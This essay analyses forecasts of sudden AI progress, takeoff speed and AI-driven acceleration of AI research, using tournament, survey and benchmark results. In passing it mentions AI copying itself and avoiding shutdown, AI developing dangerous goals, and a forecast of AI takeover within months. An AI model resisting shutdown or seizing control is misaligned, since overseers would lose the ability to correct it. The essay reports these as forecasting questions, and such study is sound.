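# Why forecasters assign near-zero probabilities to discontinuous AI progress, and how to correct it

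## What counts as sudden AI progress, and how forecasts of it are judged

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it in July 2025, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament's first results.

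Forecasters attach probabilities to claims that someone can later check. Researchers, companies and governments ask them how AI will develop, partly to learn how much warning people will have before its effects become very large. Many of the questions concern ordinary improvement, but others concern sudden change, such as a leap on some measure of ability, or a period in which years of advance fit into months. The worry is that forecasters wrongly give sudden change a near-zero probability. Here, near-zero means below about 1%, including zero, and low means from 1% to 10%. The 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold was therefore low rather than near-zero. Olympiad gold also may not have been sudden progress at all, depending on definitions that people often confuse.

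*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of technological trends by the research group AI Impacts, gives the most usable definition of a jump. It defines a discontinuity as a single advance that puts a measure of progress many years ahead of its previous trend. The size of a discontinuity, in years, is the gain since the last data point divided by the old yearly rate, minus the years that have passed. For example, suppose a test score had been rising by 4 points a year and stood at 60 two years ago, and a new system now scores 116. The gain of 56 points is 14 years of progress at the old rate. Two years have passed, so the discontinuity is 12 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

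Because of this subtraction, a measure that stays flat for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once does not count as a discontinuity (AI Impacts, 2019). The result also depends on which curve you fit to the past data. The tonnage of British warships has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years if the expected trend is a straight line or an exponential, but none if it is a suitable hyperbola. Where the data are sparse or irregular, a point far off the trend is not very surprising, so AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it is a clear break from a well-established trend.

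A jump of ten years' progress is a very high bar for AI, where people argue about jumps of a few months. A forecaster can consistently give 0.5% to a ten-year jump and 15% to a one-year jump. The question "Will progress be discontinuous?" can't be answered until someone specifies the measure of progress and the size of the jump.

### A jump, an acceleration, or a bad forecast

A hypothetical index of AI ability has gained 10 points a year. At the end of year 4, a forecaster who thinks the easy gains are over expects it to gain 5 points a year from then on. The table compares that forecast with three paths the index might take.

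| Year | Forecast | Jump | Acceleration | Steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 45 | 160 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 170 | 80 | 60 |
| 7 | 55 | 180 | 100 | 70 |
| 8 | 60 | 190 | 120 | 80 |

With the jump, the index gains 120 points in year 5. That is twelve years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is 11 years. The index then returns to its old pace. With the acceleration, the rate doubles and stays doubled, so the lead over the old trend keeps growing, but no single year stands out. "Acceleration" means this lasting rise in the rate. The steady trend is not unusual. It beats the forecast by 20 points because the forecaster expected a slowdown that didn't happen.

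Suppose someone asks the forecaster, at the end of year 4, whether the index will reach 80 by year 8, and the forecaster answers 2%. The question resolves yes in all three cases. A yes is strong evidence against the slowdown, but it was equally certain under the steady trend and the jump, so only the yearly readings in between can distinguish those two. Someone who misjudged the slope of a well-documented curve also deserves slightly less trust about rarer events such as jumps, but the miss is a much weaker reason to doubt their forecasts of jumps than an observed jump would be.

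Real series mix these shapes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put many AI tests on one numerical scale, which the research group Epoch AI maintains as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to that index and three other measures. On three of the four, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and one for all the others. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so there was both a one-off jump and an acceleration. On the index, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and the others 6. The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning coding problems, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier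 data, so a break would have been hard to detect. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers.

Over a short window, the same progress can be correctly described as a jump or an acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the pace for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model scored 16 points above one that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a pace of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the older trend of about 16. Under the discontinuity formula, the same figures give nearly twelve months of progress in a little over four, a jump of about seven months. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the same release, gives its own estimate in its title. Only later models' scores can show whether the new pace lasts.

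The choice of "old rate" can also hide an acceleration. AI Impacts generally reassesses the trend at every new data point, which suits a search for jumps. Anyone looking for an acceleration has to hold the old rate fixed, as Anterola and colleagues do, because otherwise it rises as progress speeds up and the break may never appear. How much acceleration matters is a separate choice, and companies' safety rules set different thresholds. Anthropic's is two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly the main cause. OpenAI's is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

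### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from small to very large effects on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

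"Slow" is an odd word for this, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that the word has come to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could easily take less calendar time than an abrupt one. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC.

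Christiano's test also does not identify discontinuities, as a simple model shows. The model comes from a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In it, AI can replace human labor completely, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. Total output then runs roughly 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Over the four years before it, output went from 101 to 200, so even a little growth in human output makes this a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling takes total output from 133 to 267, after a rise of only a third in the previous four years, which makes it a fast takeoff. AI output grows by a constant percentage every year in both cases, so neither contains a discontinuity in AI.

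Other definitions measure what AI can do rather than its effect on the economy. In a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. If society is slow to use such systems, takeoff could be fast by Davidson's definition and slow by Christiano's. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore give very different probabilities for "fast takeoff".

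### The feedback argument

The main argument for expecting a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Good wrote that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work "could design even better machines", and those could do the same again. The current version of the argument is about AI research. AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, and the improved systems do that work better and in greater numbers, which leads to further improvements. Software matters most because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

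A loop of this kind does not necessarily speed up. The AI workforce grows, but new ideas also get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this balance as a number r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r held at those levels and nothing else intervened, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

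Much depends on that "if". Experiments need computing power, and if they have to grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot sustain the explosion. Training data may run short. Some research tasks may be hard to automate and delay the rest, and a training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, which seems right. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that there is no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated, and that each company publishes different statistics.

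AI does already seem to be speeding up AI development, though modestly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

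The feedback argument directly supports an acceleration. Even in the most explosive of Ord's equations, ability passes through every level on the way up. Progress can still look like a series of steps because of what Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. If each model takes six months to build and brings a larger gain than the one before, the public sees a larger step every six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* contrasts the gradual story with a different route to a jump, in which a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond with nothing in between. Someone can reasonably think the single insight very unlikely and the feedback loop quite likely, but a question that uses only the word "sudden" doesn't distinguish between them.

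### Checking a forecast of 1%

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events that a forecaster puts at 5%, for example, should happen about 5% of the time. To check this, you gather resolved forecasts with the same stated probability and count how many came true. A few dozen forecasts are enough for a rough check at 50%, but at 1% even a hundred forecasts should produce only about one event, which is too few to judge calibration. Scoring rules, which grade each forecast once the outcome is known, also need many cases to be informative.

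Suppose a forecaster assigns 1% to each of 100 unrelated events whose real chance is 3%. On average, three of them will happen rather than the expected one, but about 19% of such records will contain one event or none, making the forecaster look accurate by luck. A second forecaster, for whom 1% is exactly right, will see three or more events about 8% of the time and look careless. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first forecaster's threefold error, with only a 5% risk of wrongly faulting the second, you need about 260 resolved forecasts and a rule that six or more events count as evidence of error. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes roughly ten times as many forecasts.

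Nobody has records like that for AI. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. If all 38 had been about unrelated events, each with a forecast of 1% and a real chance of 3%, there would still be a 31% chance that none of them happened. AI questions are also related, because scores on different tests all depend on how quickly a few companies improve the same models. One surprise therefore tends to bring others, and four misses may be little more evidence than one. Forecasters who predict that nothing will happen also score well in periods when little does. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

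A single event is also much stronger evidence about a low forecast than a single non-event. If the choice is between 1% and 3%, an event is three times as probable under the higher figure, while a non-event is only about 2% less probable, so it takes about 54 non-events to offset one event. A long run without events therefore only weakly supports a very low probability. One event is a fairly strong hint against it, though far from proof, since things with a 1% chance do happen.

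A takeoff would happen once, if at all, so no one will ever collect 260 resolved forecasts of it. A 0.5% forecast may be exactly right, and people overrate rare events in some settings, so raising every small probability on principle would make some forecasts worse. Showing that a forecast is too low requires evidence from outside it: AI questions that have already resolved, the frequency of jumps in other technologies, and the record of experts on earthquakes, crashes and epidemics, where extremes occur often enough to count.

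## What forecasters say when asked about sudden AI progress

Most forecasters do not give near-zero probabilities to an acceleration of AI research. Even superforecasters, who tend to give the lowest answers, gave a median of 8% in the most direct test. Near-zero answers come mainly from superforecasters, when the question is about AI's effects on the world, such as causing human extinction or doubling world energy use within a year.

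### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR ran that direct test, a pilot study, with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. The 18 participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts on AI forecasting. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning. METR warns that they do not represent AI experts in general.

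Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power of its predecessor, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, has four times the effective compute. No single test can fairly compare a 2018 model with a 2028 one, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts who judge each model's economic value.

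A threefold acceleration is larger than it sounds because growth in effective compute compounds, so tripling the pace means cubing the yearly factor. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, fourfold from more computing power and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. At triple the pace, it would grow a thousandfold a year. If computing power still grew only fourfold, better algorithms would have to account for the other 250-fold, which is about six times their old pace. Both groups in the pilot thought a large acceleration in computing power was unlikely. They considered post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful system, most likely to speed up.

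The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% probability, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked for the same probability under several hypothetical findings. When asked to assume that AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about whether AI will manage such projects. Participants found good scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, fairly uninformative, because many already expected AI to max out that benchmark by 2027. One forecaster added that the tasks are few and fixed, so developers will end up training to the test even if they don't mean to.

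The experts and superforecasters disagreed again when METR asked them to imagine that an expert panel had agreed AI can replace human researchers. The experts then thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Their skepticism only makes sense if something other than researchers' labor limits progress, most obviously computing power.

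The pilot also covered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Here the superforecasters did give near-zero probabilities, with a median below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' median was above 18% for every event. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, because both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions from very different starting points. In a hypothetical case, tripling 0.3% gives 0.9%, while tripling 18% gives 54%.

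Their written reasons explain some of this. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. That doubt is reasonable for a doubling of energy use, since power stations take years to build, but the same argument doesn't apply to a halving, which a catastrophe could cause without any construction.

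These results come from 18 people. The median of ten answers is the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth, so replacing one participant could shift it noticeably, and METR notes that participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the two medians to illustrate expert disagreement, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists them among the best evidence for an acceleration.

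### AI researchers on an intelligence explosion

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They asked some of these researchers to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to judge an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median researcher gave the argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct.

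AI Impacts reports that of the 299 people who answered, 29% considered the argument likely or quite likely, 24% chose the middle option, 24% called it unlikely and 23% called it quite unlikely. "Quite unlikely" covered probabilities from 0 to 20%, so at most 23% of respondents can have meant near zero, and probably far fewer did.

Other researchers in the survey answered different questions on the same theme. Their median probability of a dramatic speed-up in world technology was 20% within two years of such AI and 80% within thirty years. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Only the last of these four medians had changed since 2016, when it was 50%, even though ChatGPT was released during those seven years.

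These answers are all conditional on human-level AI having already arrived. A researcher who thinks it is decades away could consistently answer "even chance" here and 3% to METR's question. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents' expertise in AI research doesn't make them good forecasters.

### Where the near-zero answers are

The 2022 tournament that produced the Olympiad forecast also included AI questions that remain open. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and about 75% by 2100. Yet their median probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in any single year by 2100 was only 2.75%. Even a "slow" takeoff on Christiano's test requires growth of about 19% a year, so someone who gives 2.75% to a year of growth above 15% can't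 consistently give a higher probability to a takeoff of either kind by 2100.

The 2.75% is not a very precise belief, though. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 at 3.8%. The survey defined that term as exactly this kind of growth, yet they put the chance of the growth itself by 2100 at 3%. The experts gave 16% and 10%. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so both groups should have given the 2100 question at least as high a probability as the 2070 one.

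*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports the lowest number. For this "adversarial collaboration", held in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" domain experts, who spent eight weeks working out why they disagreed. By the end, the median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so 0.12% is the view of committed skeptics and not necessarily of superforecasters in general.

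The outcome is also extremely severe. It means human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or a world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered. Several skeptics did not find their own numbers reassuring, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The skeptics also expected powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Some of that gap may reflect a belief that people will stay in charge of very capable machines, but a median of 2450 is hard to reconcile with giving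 much weight to a fast takeoff. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which includes a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The skeptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

Superforecasters have given higher answers more recently in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs. In April and May 2026, LEAP's members forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters on average gave 23% to level 9 and 8.5% to level 10, close to the experts' 24% and 11%. Superforecasters most often rated level 8 the most likely,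 up from level 7 nine months earlier.

The median superforecaster on LEAP gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, even odds that it happens by 2047. The median expert also gives 80%, with even odds by 2050. If AGI comes, the experts give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, or about 20% overall. LEAP's members work quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 44 minutes per survey for experts in its early rounds, whereas the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours. I leave out LEAP's question about a "rapid progress" scenario, whose wording led to a dispute and a revision of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

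The table puts the main answers in order of the superforecasters' numbers. They are medians, except for LEAP's, which are averages.

| Outcome | Asked in | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 2025 | 18% | 20.5% |
| AI matters as much as the rise of humans by 2040 | 2026 | 8.5% | 11% |
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 2025 | 8% | 20% |
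| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2100 | 2022 | 2.75% | 19% |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 2022 | 1% | 3% |
| Each of METR's four extreme events | 2025 | under 0.5% | over 18% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2023 | 0.12% (skeptics) | 20% (concerned) |

Only the probabilities in the last two rows are near zero, though the 1% for AGI by 2030 is borderline. None of the rows is about a discontinuity in the strict sense.

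### The moves of autumn 2026

Several well-known forecasters changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, the group's forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

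In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. The group now infers a speedup of 1.7 from METR's work. So people who had publicly warned of an intelligence explosion also gave a low probability to a moderate acceleration less than three months away.

For one of the new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimates. The forecast therefore depends on the few simulated futures that remained, to which the model had assigned a low probability. They have not reached firm conclusions about why the model was wrong. Their simpler extrapolations don't depend on those simulations and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

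Others moved the same way. By mid-November, experts were saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, wennerberg (2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who puts the chance of misaligned AI making normal life impossible within a year at "maybe 20%".

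These people are not a representative sample of forecasters, because many of them publish out of worry about the subject. Even sympathetic readers think some have gone too far. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a lot of the shift in forecasts is people catching up with evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

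### Why the low numbers are low

METR notes that even the current pace of progress requires a rate of investment that may be unsustainable. If investment slows, algorithms have to improve even faster than in the invented example above. Experiments are another bottleneck because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Real research goals are also vaguer than benchmark tasks. Several teams in the 2022 tournament argued that current methods have limits that more computing power cannot remove, so AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

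Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at the vaguer part of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This doesn't show how much overall progress speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models that speedup with computing power and human labor held fixed, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulated runs. The biggest unknown is how fast AI research output per unit of computing power improves, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. Given this uncertainty, a forecast of 8% before 2029 is defensible, but a near-zero chance of an acceleration ever happening is not.

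Forecasters can also point to a long history of failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) starts with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. I. J. Good, the source of the feedback argument, thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Recent bold predictions haven't done much better. By September 2026, four of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had missed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was that AI would win Olympiad gold.

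This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but weak evidence about probabilities. The archive collects only failures, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, and the ledger consists of the loudest claims. Most of the old predictions were also about when human-level AI would arrive, not how fast AI would progress afterwards. Forecasters now seem to expect too little progress rather than too much. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months.

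Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. The technology critic Paris Marx, wennerberg reports, regards apocalypse scenarios as a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products. A commercial motive is a fair reason to discount a company's own forecasts. But it doesn't explain why superforecasters, who have no AI to sell, give a threefold acceleration an 8% probability, or why Chan and colleagues, who include university researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, take the possibility of an explosion seriously.

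The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had a more general reason. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Such distrust can produce a near-zero forecast because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. The Forecasting Research Institute identifies four main points of disagreement: how soon AI will far exceed people, how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone will remain difficult, and how well society will respond. If you give each of the four a 20% chance of going badly, and powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving, the product is 0.14%, close to the skeptics' answer. At 70% each, it is about 22%, close to the concerned group's. Neither group calculated its forecast this way, but moderate disagreements on four questions can produce forecasts that differ more than a hundredfold.

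Multiplying the probabilities only works if each one is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have already gone badly. If AI has far surpassed people and has dangerous goals, society has probably already responded poorly, so the later probabilities should be higher than they look in isolation. The concerned group also started from a different precedent, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as with large mammals on most continents. Neither group changed its forecasts much in eight weeks. The skeptics said demonstrations would sway them, for example if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the answer to even the best such question that resolves by 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

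Another reason for low numbers is that organizations may be slow to use AI, even if it is powerful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both were transformative. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. If the comparison holds, AI's effects will depend heavily on how fast institutions can change. A hospital that buys a much better diagnostic system still has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a smarter system does not shorten all of that work.

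This seems to me the best reason for a low probability on questions about economic growth and energy use. It is a much weaker reason on METR's question about effective compute, because the companies that build AI can use it in their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts. It is also weak for misuse, since someone who makes a pathogen with AI doesn't need any institution to adopt anything. A forecaster could accept the whole argument and still consistently give 20% to a threefold acceleration, 3% to growth above 15%, and well over 0.5% to a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

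## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The Olympiad forecast came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is still one of the fairest tests of how well people predict AI. Its organizers wrote the questions in 2022, years before anyone knew the answers, and put them to 169 superforecasters and domain experts. The table, based on figures from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability that each group assigned to what later happened on four AI benchmarks.

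| Benchmark | What it tests | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal performance | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes sees a 9% outcome. Four such outcomes together are harder to attribute to bad luck, but how much harder depends on how closely the questions are related. They are plainly not independent, since a better language model tends to score higher on all four. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the four results a 1-in-32,000 chance on the superforecasters' numbers and a 1-in-500 chance on the experts'. If a single cause decided all four, the chance of getting them all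 would equal the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold. So even under the assumption most favorable to the forecasters, the superforecasters gave the combined result about a 1-in-43 chance, and the experts about 1 in 12.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all six of these questions, which made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Raising every forecast of technological progress to correct for the misses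 on AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

Over all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted, which favored such formulas, but the result still casts some doubt on adjusting trends by judgment. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so accuracy so far doesn't help much in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

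Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test of takeoff, bet on the same Olympiad result with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects far more abrupt progress than he does. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of AI reaching gold level by 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Google DeepMind's system then reached that level with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did, someone who had trusted them equally should now modestly favor Yudkowsky, by about two to one, on similar questions. The result is even weaker evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, because a steeper but steady trend would also have won Yudkowsky the bet.

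### Test scores since 2025

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. The starting values in the table include the scores of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that appeared around the same time.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
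|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

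The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good overall. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The biggest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where some respondents hadn't extrapolated the trend at all and many assumed that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

AI Digest's readers are unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Readers who gave such early dates were no more accurate than the rest, which suggests that the group didn't do well just because it expects fast progress in general and the year happened to be a fast one.

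The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has done worse than AI Digest's respondents, who made their forecast more than half a year earlier. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most members, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, proved wrong even sooner. In November and December 2025 the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented below the article that the test set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved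 five, and the forecast of 14% amounted to about two. Earlier models had each solved only one, but they had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that some AI could already solve. The forecast was clearly too low, but a gain of two problems is poor evidence of a jump.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon suggest where the error comes from. The time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, while the survey was still open.

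METR had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours on April 20, that rate gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, the same as the experts' median. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated data, the horizon had by then been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The faster rate gives about 7.5 hours at the end of the year. Nobody knows how many panelists did such a calculation, but their forecasts look as if they extended the old trend after growth had sped up. The same analysis predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, so the old rate was a defensible choice.

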